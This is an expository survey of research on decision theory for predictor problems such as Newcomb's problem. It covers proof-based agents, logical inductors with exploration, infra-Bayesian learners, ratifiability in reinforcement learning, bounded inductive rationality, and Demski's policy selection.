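A reader of Slepnev's post made the obvious suggestion that the agent shouldn't compute the forecast, since Omega would then foresee that the agent wasn't going to simulate it. Slepnev replied that the existing formal versions of UDT have no concept of stopping thinking, so the agent can effectively see into both boxes whether it wants to or not. He wanted a general theory that would handle this problem without special instructions.

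One commenter asked what would happen if the agent discovered the danger itself, by proving that relying on any proof longer than a certain length would earn it only $1,000. If proofs could refer to their own length, the agent might see that long proofs lead to $1,000 or nothing and choose a shorter one that leads to $1,000,000. Another participant answered that the agent could prove this but couldn't respond to it. Finding the long proof does no harm if the agent doesn't use it, but the agent's code makes it act on the best payoff it has proved, without deciding which proofs to ignore.

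In a different proposal, the agent first tries to prove that some other program in its world returns the same answer as it does. If it succeeds, it replaces both answers with a single variable and compares the payoffs for each value of that variable. The commenter who suggested this thought that the agent could still prove the match after computing the forecast. It would then vary the forecast along with its choice, even though it knew what the forecast was, and would one-box.

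This agent would correctly two-box against Kosoy's constant predictor. If it proved that its answer matched a constant forecast of two-boxing, it would treat the forecast as changing with its answer and one-box, so the two wouldn't match. A sound theory therefore can't give it that proof. However, the proposal requires the agent to prove an exact match, which it can't do if the predictor is right only 99% of the time. The proposal also drops the rule that keeps the agent from proving what it will do. The commenter hypothesized that a well-behaved agent doesn't need this rule.

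Someone else proposed an agent that assigns a probability to Omega's stronger axioms being consistent. If that probability is high, Omega is probably accurate, and the agent might one-box. A critic pointed out that the agent could treat its own two-boxing as evidence that the axioms are inconsistent. In that case Omega might have wrongly forecast one-boxing, so two-boxing would look profitable. The proposer had no proof that the agent would avoid this reasoning. He feared it would behave sensibly only if it didn't trust itself too much, and such an agent would struggle with plans that rely on its own later decisions.

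Demski examines early stopping more closely in a comment on his post *Predictable Exploration*. In his version, the agent reasons in PA, and Omega reasons in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. Omega fills the box only if it can prove within time T1 that the agent one-boxes. The agent has a much longer time, T2.

Now suppose an agent always stops after a time T0, much shorter than T1 but long enough to find some useful proofs. It can reason that if it one-boxes, there is a short proof that it does, and Omega will find this proof and fill the box. It doesn't need to know whether Omega's axioms are sound, because it only needs Omega to find one particular proof. It hasn't had time to prove that any act pays more, so it one-boxes and gets the million.

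But an agent that always stopped this early would do badly in problems that reward longer thought. Demski wants the agent to decide for itself when to stop. It would have to reason that if it one-boxes now, Omega will be able to prove that it does and will fill the box, but if it keeps thinking, Omega won't be able to prove what it does and the agent will get at most the prize in the clear box.

This works only if, at some moment, the agent has thought briefly enough that it can still prove Omega would be able to follow its reasoning, but long enough to check that Omega won't prove anything false in the time available. Without that check, the agent can't rule out that Omega will wrongly forecast one-boxing and that the agent could get the money from both boxes by waiting.

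Demski thinks it very unlikely that there is such a moment, because the bounded version of Löb's theorem suggests that even checking the proofs up to a given length may take too much computation. By the time the agent had checked Omega's reasoning, its own reasoning would probably be too long for Omega to follow. Demski doesn't prove that the two conditions can never hold together. He expects a logical inductor to have a better chance of finding a suitable moment, because it can come to trust a predictor with stronger axioms without first proving the predictor sound.

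## A repeated game in which the agent tests its influence

An agent that meets the same predictor many times could find out by experiment whether the forecast depends on its choice. It could one-box in some rounds and two-box in others, and compare the payoffs. People learn that a switch controls a light in the same way, without needing to understand the wiring. But a predictor, unlike a light, may anticipate the experiment, and the result depends on whether it does.

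### An agent that bets on what it will do

Much of the work on this question uses logical inductors, which Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues at MIRI invented. A logical inductor runs a market in mathematical statements. Every day it sets a price between 0 and 1 for each statement. A share pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so the price works as a probability. The traders are programs that can each do only a modest amount of computation, and the inductor sets its prices so that none of them can make an unlimited profit while risking a limited sum. If the inductor kept pricing statements about the digits of π at 0.5 when a simple rule would have predicted those digits, a trader that used the rule could make such a profit. The inductor's prices must therefore eventually reflect the rule.

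An agent can use the inductor to estimate its expected payoff conditional on each act, then take the act with the highest estimate. This is evidential decision theory using the market's probabilities. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant gives such an agent a repeated five-and-ten problem, with a payoff of 0.5 for taking the $5 and 1 for taking the $10.

The agent may take the $5 every day. A trader who starts with most of the money in the market can bet that taking the $10 would pay nothing. The agent then avoids the $10, so, as with a spurious proof, it never finds out that the trader was wrong. A reader suggested adding other traders with enough money to keep the probability of each act above some minimum. Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't hurt the rich trader, who loses money only if the agent takes the $10.

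The usual remedy is exploration. If the inductor gives an act a probability below some small number ε, the agent takes that act. Otherwise it takes the act with the highest expected payoff. *Musings on Exploration* also counts the implicit chicken rule of proof-based agents as exploration. In the five-and-ten problem, exploration makes the rich trader lose money now and then, so the agent learns what the $10 is worth and takes it on all but a fraction ε of days.

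Exploring can be dangerous, since an agent that explores over many decisions will sooner or later take a disastrous act. *A difficulty with density zero exploration* examines a possible remedy, which is to explore less and less often so that the share of exploratory acts approaches zero. It shows that the agent may then stop exploring altogether if it has to wait a long time to learn whether it explored. A trader who tried to profit from the market's mistakes about exploration could run up unlimited debts while waiting for the results.

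### What an unforeseen act reveals

Garrabrant's second example is close to Newcomb's problem. The agent again takes $5 or $10, but its payoff is now

U = (A + 100 × P(A = 5)) / 1000,

where A is the amount it takes and P(A = 5) is the probability that the inductor gives to its taking the $5. The agent gains a little by taking the larger amount and a lot if the market expects it to take the smaller one. Taking the $5 therefore corresponds to one-boxing. The market is the predictor, and it knows exactly as much as the agent, because the agent uses the same market to make its decision.

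If the agent explores on one day in a hundred, the payoffs are:

| | Payoff for taking $5 | Payoff for taking $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent usually takes $5, so P(A = 5) is 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| Agent usually takes $10, so P(A = 5) is 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

Suppose the agent starts out taking the $5. It gets 0.104 on an ordinary day and 0.109 on the rare days when it explores by taking the $10, so it learns that the $10 is better and switches. The market soon predicts this, and the agent's ordinary payoff falls to 0.011, about a tenth of what it was at the start. When the agent explores by taking the $5, it gets only 0.006, which seems to confirm that it was right to switch.

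The agent has measured these payoffs correctly. On any given day the price is already set, and taking the $10 adds 0.005 whatever the price is. But the market doesn't predict the exploratory acts, so the agent learns only the effects of unpredicted acts. To learn what predictability is worth, it would have to compare 0.104 with 0.011. Those payoffs come from different long-run policies, and the agent can't move from one to the other with a single unpredicted act.

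The agent would reach the opposite conclusion if the predictor could foresee when it explores. Taking the $5 while exploring would then yield about 0.105 and taking the $10 about 0.010, so the agent would learn to take the $5. Exploration therefore tests whether the forecast depends on the agent's individual acts, including unusual ones. Even if it doesn't, the agent can still strongly influence the forecast through its habits.

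The same thing can happen in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose an agent starts by cooperating with an opponent of similar power who tries to imitate it. The opponent can't foresee the agent's exploratory defections and keeps cooperating, so the agent does better in those rounds. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this, and both end up worse off.

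### Exploring in public

In *Predictable Exploration*, Demski suggests that the agent should explore in a way others can foresee. It could choose when to explore using a pseudorandom rule simple enough for the predictor to work out. In Garrabrant's example, the market would then predict that the agent will take the $5 on the days when it explores by doing so, and the agent would learn how good the outcome is when it takes the $5 predictably.

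Demski names two difficulties. The first is that the agent's own inductor can also work out the rule. On a day when the agent is certain to take the $5, its estimate of what the $10 would pay is conditional on something it knows won't happen. Exploration was supposed to keep such estimates reliable by giving every action some chance of being taken, but it no longer does this if the agent can foresee when it will explore. The second difficulty arises when the predictor has interests of its own. Predictable one-boxing earns the agent a million dollars, but predictable cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma encourages the other player to defect, so the agent would probably learn to defect as well.

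Demski would have the agent deal with opponents of this kind by exploring policies instead of acts. One such policy, NicerBot, estimates the probability that the other player will cooperate and cooperates with a slightly higher probability. A player who could see that it faced NicerBot would have a reason to cooperate, and the agent would learn that NicerBot does well. But Demski points out that players built on logical inductors in the usual way would defect against NicerBot anyway. He adds that a cleverer player, who could see that its own behaviour was teaching the agent what to do, might defect until the agent adopted an even more generous policy.

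To keep the agent from foreseeing its own exploration, Demski proposes that it decide using the beliefs of an inductor that has run for less time. That inductor can't predict the exploration, but other players who think for longer can.

A commenter on the post suggested that in ordinary exploration, the agent acts unpredictably to cut every link it can between itself and whatever might predict it. If something still varies with the agent's acts, the agent concludes that it controls that thing. The commenter objected that this strict test also destroys links worth keeping, such as a short line of reasoning that would let a partner foresee the agent's cooperation. In matching pennies, by contrast, the agent would want to cut the link.

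### Learning from rewards

Finnveden (2019) pointed out in *Formalising decision theory is hard* that nobody has a formal theory that gives the right answer in all the standard toy problems. Kosoy replied under the post that decision theorists are wrong to start by giving the agent a model of the world and asking how it should choose, without asking how it could have learned the model, which would normally take many rounds.

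Kosoy claims that any reinforcement learner will learn to one-box if it faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly. A reinforcement learner is a program that tries different acts, receives a numerical reward after each, and shifts towards the acts that have brought high rewards. It resembles a causal decision theorist because it treats its acts as free inputs to the world. But it has no reason to distinguish physical influences from other kinds. Since the opaque box has been full whenever it one-boxed, it learns to treat taking one box as the cause of the money appearing.

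Her standard for a good learner is low regret, meaning that it earns nearly as much as the best policy would have. The usual guarantees of low regret require the learner's hypotheses to include a complete and correct description of its environment. The learner can't have such a description if the environment contains Omega, because Omega models the learner and is more complicated than the learner is. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy makes the related point that agents that reason about themselves can't have perfect models of themselves either.

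Her solution is to use incomplete models, each of which describes some regularity in the world and leaves everything else open. The agent assumes the worst about whatever the model leaves open, works out what each policy would guarantee, and chooses the policy with the best guarantee. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning with such models.

Kosoy illustrates the method with a problem called XOR blackmail. A reliable predictor writes to a homeowner asking for money. It sends the letter only if either the house has termites or the homeowner will pay, but not both. Homeowners who get the letter and pay therefore have no termites, so an evidential decision theorist pays because paying is evidence that the house has none. A causal decision theorist refuses because paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites.

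Suppose that the problem repeats, that termites infest the house in 1% of rounds, and that they cost $1,000,000. Two incomplete models fit everything the agent sees:

- Termites come in 1% of rounds, whatever letters arrive and whatever the agent pays. An agent that never pays is then guaranteed an average loss of no more than $10,000 a round.
- If the agent pays the blackmailer, there are no termites. This model leaves open whether a letter will ever arrive. In the worst case none does and the house has termites every round, so the model guarantees only that the agent will lose no more than $1,000,000.

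The agent follows the model with the better guarantee and refuses to pay. Its own observations could never refute the claim that paying keeps termites away, but it doesn't need to refute the claim. It ignores the claim because it can't rely on it. The agent decides based on what it can secure for itself, rather than looking for a proof or an experiment, so it doesn't have to determine separately which facts depend on its choice.

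An ordinary model of an environment predicts each observation from the acts and observations before it, which leaves no room for a forecast of what the agent has yet to do. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* generalises the standard mathematics of partly observable environments to make room for one. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learner and tried it on Newcomb's problem. Their clear box holds $1 and their opaque box $10 or nothing. The agent one-boxes with probability p, and a predictor of accuracy α reads p and forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent's expected payoff is then

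10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p).

This rises with p when 10(2α − 1) > 1, or α > 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it.

The result shows that the program can use a dependence between its policy and the forecast, but not that it can discover one. The programmers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so, as Aryal and colleagues say, it had nothing to learn.

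Another experiment compares an infra-Bayesian agent, which plans for the worst, with an ordinary Bayesian learner. Each agent chooses between two levers, and in risky worlds the lever that usually gives the higher reward sometimes brings a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky and the Bayesian wrongly believed that 1% were, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median total regret of 9.6, against 609.6 for the Bayesian. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian knew it, the infra-Bayesian agent did worse, with a regret of 39.6 against 0.4.

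### Will the agent make up its mind?

Demski worried that Kosoy's learner might never settle down against a predictor much slower than itself. Suppose the agent has been two-boxing and getting $1,000 a round. The hypothesis "I control the forecast" then looks attractive, since it predicts $1,000,000 for one-boxing. So the agent starts to one-box, and the predictor starts to fill the box. Now the hypothesis "I don't control the forecast" looks attractive, because it predicts an extra $1,000 for taking both boxes. The agent might switch between the two hypotheses forever, or end up two-boxing.

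Kosoy answered that it depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, and is simple enough for the agent to model, the agent will discover that one-boxing for long enough fills the box, and will settle on one-boxing. The agent still correctly believes that two-boxing brings an extra $1,000 in a single round, but it also knows what happens in later rounds. If the predictor analyses only the agent's source code, not its past choices, Kosoy expects the agent to settle on two-boxing. She doesn't count this as a failure because she doubts it is fair to demand success against such weak predictors.

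This resolves the worry about alternation but loses some of what Demski wanted. In the case where Kosoy's agent learns to one-box, its choice causally influences later forecasts, so causal decision theorists would one-box there too.

She later sketched an agent that could do better. Before each round, the predictor sees the agent's internal state and tries to simulate it. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs programs that require more computation than the predictor can manage, in which case the predictor might, for example, forecast two-boxing by default. The agent can then learn the incomplete model that if it runs no such programs and takes one box, the box will be full, which guarantees it $1,000,000. It might also learn exactly how the forecast depends on its state, but this rule doesn't specify what state it will be in, so it guarantees only $1,000. The agent therefore limits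 its computation and one-boxes. The proof-based agents that could compute the forecast had no way to decide against doing so, but this agent learns from experience that computing too much is bad for it.

### Policies that survive their own test

Kosoy's claim that any reinforcement learner will one-box seems to conflict with a theorem in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021). The paper studies learners that estimate the value of each act and usually take the act with the highest estimate. The learners' rewards depend on the act and also directly on the policy, meaning the probabilities with which the learner chooses its acts.

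They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if every act it sometimes chooses is a best act, given that the agent is following that policy. The term comes from a doctrine in philosophy on which a decision is rational only if the agent would still endorse the chosen act after taking the decision into account. The theorem makes two assumptions:

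- In the long run, the learner almost always takes an act whose estimated value is at or very near the highest.
- If its policy settles down, its estimates approach the true expected rewards of all the acts under that policy.

Several standard algorithms meet the second condition if they keep trying every act forever, adjust their estimates at a suitable rate, and face rewards that change smoothly with the policy. The proof is that if the learner settled on a policy under which some other act gave a higher reward, its estimates would eventually reflect this and it would move away from the policy.

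In their version of Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability that the agent one-boxes. The predictor forecasts one-boxing with the same probability p, but can't foresee how the agent's randomisation will turn out. One-boxing pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 10p + 5. Two-boxing is always better by 5, so the only ratifiable policy is to two-box every time. But the average payoff of the whole policy is

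p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest when the agent always one-boxes. A learner that meets the theorem's assumptions can't settle on the best policy, which would earn it twice as much.

The apparent conflict with Kosoy comes from different assumptions about what the predictor foresees. Bell and colleagues mention that if it forecasts the act itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't outwit it by randomising, then Newcomb's problem is an ordinary learning problem, in which a standard learner will find that one-boxing has the higher average reward. They think their own version, where the predictor knows the agent's probabilities, is more realistic for computer programs, because someone who reads a program's source code can learn its probabilities without being able to foresee each pseudorandom choice. Kosoy noted in her exchange with Demski that a predictor who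 responds to the agent's probabilities is harder to learn about. She thought an incomplete model could describe such a predictor but would be complicated.

Endless exploration rules out one-boxing here. If the learner eventually stops trying some acts, Bell and colleagues can prove only that all the acts it still takes must be equally good. Any policy that always chooses the same act meets this condition, so a learner that gave up two-boxing early on could keep one-boxing for ever, and it would succeed because it had stopped exploring.

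The paper gives an everyday example of the problem. A self-driving car could compare careful and aggressive driving by picking a style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so careful days bring fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys. But if the car always drives carefully and people learn this, they cut in front of it, and its journeys take much longer than they did in the experiment.

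Some learners never settle. In Death in Damascus, the agent goes to one of two cities and dies if Death has predicted its choice, so its best policy is to toss a coin. A learner that always favours the act with the higher estimate can't settle on a coin toss. Bell and colleagues tested a softmax learner, which chooses higher-valued acts more often and becomes less random over time, on a variant where the best policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. They tried many settings, with at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds at each. The learner reliably found the best policy as long as its randomness declined slowly enough. In a form of rock-paper-scissors where a loss is ten times as large as a win, their learners kept cycling between the three moves, though the researchers could not prove that the cycling never ends.

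An agent could avoid the trap in Newcomb's problem by assigning values to whole policies, since 5 + 5p is highest when the agent always one-boxes. Bell and colleagues cite earlier results in which learners that do this usually converge to the best policy they consider. Demski's exploration of policies uses a similar idea. But the agent has to commit to each policy long enough for the predictor to respond, and there are many more policies than acts.

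### Hypotheses that keep their promises

The theories so far all require a value for the reward an act would have brought if the agent had taken it. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) does not. Its agent faces a series of decision problems. In each one, it picks an option, estimates the reward, and then learns the reward of only the option it chose. The agent also has a large set of hypotheses, each of which is a program that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward.

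Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent rational if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not be too high on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of what it promised. They build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in each round. The hypothesis that promises the most wins, pays what it promised and collects the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but small allowances give each of them another chance later.

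They prove that if some option pays at least a certain amount whenever the agent chooses it, and the hypotheses can compute which option and what amount, the agent will earn at least that amount on average in the long run. Suppose Omega is never wrong. The hypothesis "take one box and get $1,000,000" is then correct every time the agent tests it, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. After that, the agent's estimates are at least $1,000,000. It can't overestimate forever, so it must earn this much on average, which requires one-boxing in nearly every round. A similar theorem covers random rewards. If one-boxing pays $1,000,000 with probability 99%, independently in each round, the agent will average at least $990,000.

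The words "whenever the agent chooses it" matter because they include the tests. In Garrabrant's example, the market can't foresee tests, and the same theorem leads to the opposite answer. A hypothesis that can read the day's price could recommend the $10 and promise exactly (10 + 100 × P(A = 5)) / 1000. Taking the $10 would always pay that amount. To earn that much on average, the agent has to take the $10 nearly every day, because the $5 always pays 0.005 less.

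The same reasoning applies to any forecast that the hypotheses can compute in advance. A hypothesis could recommend taking both boxes and promise exactly what they contain, and the agent would learn to two-box. This doesn't contradict the result about a perfect Omega, because a predictor no stronger than the hypotheses can't always be right about the agent. That follows from Oesterheld and colleagues' proof that their agent needs slightly more computing power than its hypotheses have. The agent learns to one-box against predictors whose forecasts its hypotheses can't compute, so it has the same trouble with weak predictors as the proof-based agent.

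Their paper also raises a problem for anyone who wants low regret. Suppose an agent one-boxes with probability p, and one-boxing is worth 1/4 + p/2 while two-boxing is worth p/4 more. An agent that always one-boxes earns 0.75, and one that always two-boxes earns 0.25. In multi-armed bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards, people usually measure regret as the value of the best option minus what the agent earned, holding fixed how the agent actually chose. Here that is p²/4, which is 0.25 for the one-boxer and zero for the two-boxer, so the agent minimises its regret by always two-boxing, which earns the least. If regret means the shortfall from the best policy, as it does for Kosoy, the one-boxer has none. Choosing between these definitions repeats the disagreement between two-boxers and one-boxers, which data cannot settle.

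### A forecast faced once

Even a long and successful series of rounds can leave an agent unsure what it has learned. Imagine two versions of Omega. One simply forecasts that the agent will do whatever it did last time, and the other really foresees each choice. An agent that has always one-boxed gets $1,000,000 a round from either, so its record doesn't tell it which it is facing. It could find out by taking both boxes once and then going back to one:

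| | Omega copies the last choice | Omega foresees each choice |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Agent takes one box in the next round | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Total | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |

The test costs $999,000 in either case, so the agent can't tell the two versions apart from its average earnings alone. It has to look at when the loss arrives. While many rounds remain, the agent has little reason to run the test, because one-boxing is the best policy against both versions.

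The difference matters in the final round. Against the Omega that copies, the agent can take both boxes and gain $1,000, since there are no later forecasts for its choice to affect. Against the Omega that foresees, it would lose $999,000. Demski argued to Kosoy that an agent that one-boxes only for the sake of later rounds will two-box in the last one, and that a predictor can foresee this even with little computing power. The agent then has no reason to one-box in the second-to-last round either, and the same argument can apply to many earlier rounds in turn.

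An agent that cares little about the future has the same problem in every round. With the usual prizes and an Omega that copies, the problem arises only if the agent values a dollar in the next round at less than a tenth of a cent now. Kosoy held that such an agent should two-box because it prefers the immediate $1,000. Demski agreed for predictors that know only the agent's past choices. But if the predictor had studied the agent beforehand, an agent disposed to one-box would have found the box full from the first round, so impatience can't justify two-boxing.

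Demski suggests instead that the agent practice by thinking. Before it first faces a predictor, it could spend part of its time on smaller problems of the same kind, chosen at random, and treat each as a separate game in which only that game's score counts. It might notice that agents who decide early, while the predictor can still follow their reasoning, tend to find the box full. Kosoy thought this sounded fairly reasonable and offered her agent that avoids programs that take a lot of computation as a way to do it.

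Practice helps only if the practice problems resemble the real one in the respects that matter, and the agent can't check this by repetition. It has to judge from what it knows about the predictor whether the real forecast was made by foresight, by habit or by a rule that ignores the agent. Oesterheld and colleagues accept a similar limit in their own theory, which requires an agent to choose well in the long run but allows it to get any particular decision wrong.

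## Fixing a policy before the forecast can be computed

An agent with enough computing power can lose its control over a forecast by computing it. It could avoid this by deciding how it will act before it computes the forecast, and then computing further. Soares and Fallenstein discussed policy selection in 2015 as a recent idea in decision theory. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, turned it into a definite procedure for agents whose beliefs come from a logical inductor.

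### Choosing a rule early and using it late

Suppose the agent has time to run its inductor for n days before it acts. Let Pₙ stand for all the prices in the market on day n, and let f(n) be a much smaller number, such as the logarithm of n. If the logarithm is to base 2 and n is about a million, f(n) is about 20. The agent then does the following:

1. It runs the inductor to day f(n).
2. It uses those early prices to estimate the payoff it would get under each rule on a list, and picks the rule with the highest estimate. Now and then it picks a rule at random instead.
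3. It runs the inductor on to day n.
4. It gives the later prices, Pₙ, to the rule, and does what the rule returns.

A rule here is a program that takes the whole set of later prices and returns an act. One rule is "take one box whatever the prices are". Another is "take the act with the highest expected payoff on day n", which an ordinary inductor-based agent always follows. The early stage can choose a rule like the second to leave a decision to later thought when it expects later thought to help.

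The early market has run for too few days to trade in statements about a number as large as n, so it estimates how well a rule would do for an unspecified x whose early stage falls on the current day. The rule can use the actual n later. The list of rules must also grow slowly. Otherwise, the top-ranked rule would often be one the market had overrated, and traders would not have time to find such rules and profit by betting against them.

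The random choices in step 2 follow a pattern that the market on day f(n) can't predict but a longer computation can. This is the predictable exploration that Demski had proposed earlier. A predictor that runs for longer than f(n) can predict which rule the agent is trying, so the agent learns how well each rule does when the predictor has predicted it. Like ordinary exploration, predictable exploration solves the five-and-ten problem.

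### The forecast while it is still open

In Demski's version of Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor consults the same kind of market but stops on day g(n), after day f(n) and before day n.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| f(n) | The agent picks a rule. It can't yet compute the forecast. |
| g(n) | The predictor has had time to repeat the agent's choice of rule. It sets the contents of the box. |
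| n | The agent can compute the forecast. Its rule returns an act. |

On day f(n), the market has no firm price for "the box is full". But its prices imply that if the rule is "always one-box", the predictor will discover this and fill the box, and that if the rule leads to two-boxing, the predictor will leave it empty. The estimated payoffs are $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent picks the one-boxing rule. By day n, it may be certain that the box is full, and the prices will then favour taking both boxes, but the rule does not depend on those prices.

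If f(n) comes after g(n) instead, the market has already computed the forecast when the agent compares rules. The box's contents then seem the same under every rule, so the agent two-boxes and finds the box empty, just as it would without policy selection.

Demski considers two ways the predictor might act on its forecast. It could fill the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will one-box, or it could put in an amount proportional to its confidence. Suppose the agent's rule is to one-box with probability q, using a source of randomness that the predictor can't foresee, and the predictor has learned q. With the usual prizes, the average payoffs are:

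| Rule | Predictor with a 95% cutoff | Predictor that pays in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-box with probability 96% | $1,000,040 | $960,040 |
| One-box with probability 90% | $100 | $900,100 |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent does best against the cutoff predictor by one-boxing just often enough to keep the predictor's estimate of q above 95%. The box is then always full, and the agent also collects the $1,000 in nearly one round in twenty, which adds almost $50 to its average. It needs to one-box slightly more often than the cutoff requires, because the estimate is accurate only in the long run. The average against the proportional predictor is $1,000 + $999,000q, so the agent should always one-box.

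The agent earns the extra money in the cutoff case only because the predictor cannot foresee its random choices. If the predictor could foresee the rounds in which the agent two-boxes, it would leave the box empty in those rounds, and the agent that one-boxes 96% of the time would average $960,040 here too.

### Why a rule and not an act

More simply, the agent could choose its action on day f(n) and stop thinking. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* considers an agent that judges its actions by its early beliefs alone. This agent one-boxes in Agent Simulates Predictor, but it does badly if the best choice also depends on something it could only work out later, such as whether a bonus that sometimes makes two-boxing worthwhile is present.

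For example, suppose that each round uses a new digit of π, and that taking both boxes brings an extra $2,000,000 when the digit is 7. The early market can't compute these digits, so it prices two-boxing at $201,000 ($1,000 plus a tenth of the bonus) and one-boxing at $1,000,000. An agent that chooses its act early therefore one-boxes every time and never gets the bonus. If it instead chooses a rule early, it can pick "take both boxes when the later prices show that the digit is 7, and otherwise take one". This rule averages $1,100,100 against the proportional predictor, whether or not the predictor can compute the digits.

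The post on differential privacy describes an attempt to get the same benefit without choosing a rule in advance. Differential privacy is the study of how to release useful facts from data without revealing protected ones. Here the protected fact is the forecast. The agent condenses its later knowledge into a summary that is statistically independent of the forecast but contains as much information as possible about everything else. It then uses that summary to judge what each act would lead to.

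The idea is attractive because the agent would no longer have to rely on an early and ignorant view of the whole world. But the author later warned that the post has major flaws. The theorem and the examples don't work with the measure of information the post uses, and much depends on the programmer choosing the right variables for the agent to summarise.

### Paying Omega when the digit comes out even

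Policy selection has more controversial consequences in counterfactual mugging, a problem that Nesov published in 2009. Omega tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent a larger sum, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that has seen the coin land tails can only lose by paying, though before the toss it would have wanted to commit to paying.

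*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* replaces the coin with the millionth digit of π, which is determined by arithmetic rather than chance. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been even. When Omega asks for the money, the agent has enough computing power to prove that the digit is even.

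The post's argument for paying starts with an AI that has to write a successor program to face Omega in its place. The AI can't compute the digit, but the successor will be able to. The AI only has to decide whether the successor pays if asked, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. At even odds the bet is worth $4,950, so the AI writes a program that pays. If the AI would have refused to pay in the successor's position, it has written a program that reasons differently from itself. But paying is startling too, according to the post, because an agent that pays must go on caring about what happens if the digit is odd, even when it sees that the digit is even as clearly as it sees that 2 + 2 = 4.

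In Demski's procedure, the answer depends on what the market knows on day f(n). Let e be the probability it then gives to the digit being even. The rule "pay if asked" is worth

$10,000 × (1 − e) − $100 × e,

which is more than nothing as long as e is below about 0.99. If the digit is too hard for the early market, e is near one half and the agent pays. If the early market can compute the digit and finds that it is even, e is near 1 and the agent refuses. Two agents could therefore have exactly the same knowledge when Omega asks, and give different answers because one of them chose its rule later than the other.

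Making f grow more slowly can get the agent to pay for easier digits. Demski regards this as a trade-off, because an agent that chooses its rule while it is unsure of easy facts must also take crazier possibilities seriously. A commenter on the post about the digit of π argued that if Omega's "coin" were the statement that 1 is not equal to 1, nobody would have committed to paying in advance, because they would already have known how it lands.

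Another commenter doubted that the problem makes sense. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done after verifying that it is even, but a sound verification would have shown that it is odd. Someone replied that Omega could compare the lengths of proofs. If it finds a much shorter proof of "if the digit is even, the agent pays" than of "if the digit is even, the agent doesn't pay", it should conclude that the agent would pay. Someone objected that when the digit is very easy to compute, the agent may be unable to make the favourable proof shorter, and would lose the money through no fault of its own. Omega's task is easier if the agent chooses a rule early. If the rule is to pay whenever Omega asks, Omega can predict from the rule that the agent would pay, without imagining a different π.

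The case for the early rule is still weaker here than in Agent Simulates Predictor. In that problem, the agent that sticks to its rule gets a million dollars, whereas here, if the digit is even, it pays $100 and nobody receives the $10,000. Its policy comes out ahead only over many rounds with different digits, where it averages about $4,950 a round and an agent that always refuses gets nothing.

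### How early is early enough?

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick", although he thinks it solves more problems at once than any other trick he knows of. Its success depends on f, because the agent must choose its rule after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns anything it would do better to ignore. The procedure doesn't include a way to find that moment.

Demski's results describe only the agent's long-run behavior, which takes very long to reach when f grows slowly. If f is the logarithm to base 2, an agent whose early market has run for 1,000 days must go on to day 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a 302-digit number that no physical computer could reach. A faster-growing f gives the early market more time, but also lets it compute more predictors' forecasts before the agent fixes its policy.

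In some problems, there is no good time to fix the policy. Demski imagines an agent whose creator wanted it to plant flowers, and ran its code only after checking that it would. The agent would rather not plant, but it prefers planting to never having existed. If it doesn't yet know on day f(n) whether it exists, it will choose to plant, just as it chooses to one-box. But if it already knows from its starting axioms or its senses that it exists, making f smaller won't help. Demski also expects the procedure to fail at Troll Bridge for any f that keeps growing, because the early market will eventually find the proof that crossing is disastrous.

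Stuart Armstrong, commenting on the post, asked whether the agent could look for such problems at the very beginning and immediately decide how to handle them. Demski answered that a newly opened market can't reason well enough to recognise them. He also doubted that information divides neatly into what one should use and what one should ignore. An agent has to ask how its action should respond to each piece of information, which is already policy selection.

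Years later, Richard Ngo suggested adding another stage, in which the agent would run its inductor to day f(f(n)) and use those beliefs to decide how its beliefs on day f(n) should determine the rule. Demski preferred to look for a way to respect human intuitions about what to ignore, because mistakes in either direction could be serious. An AI that ignored too much might give up control to beings that people don't think exist, and one that considered too much might miss chances to cooperate with distant agents who reason as it does.

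Martín Soto replied that he and Demski had tried extra stages, which do help in particular cases. But the agent then makes its first choice with even less information than before, and everything else still depends on that choice. A stage is too early if it comes after too little information has been taken in, and too late if it comes after too much. Soto argued that nobody can find the right point in general without already knowing which information matters, and that knowledge requires either long thought beforehand or lucky starting beliefs. He concluded that researchers should study which choices of f work well in the actual world.

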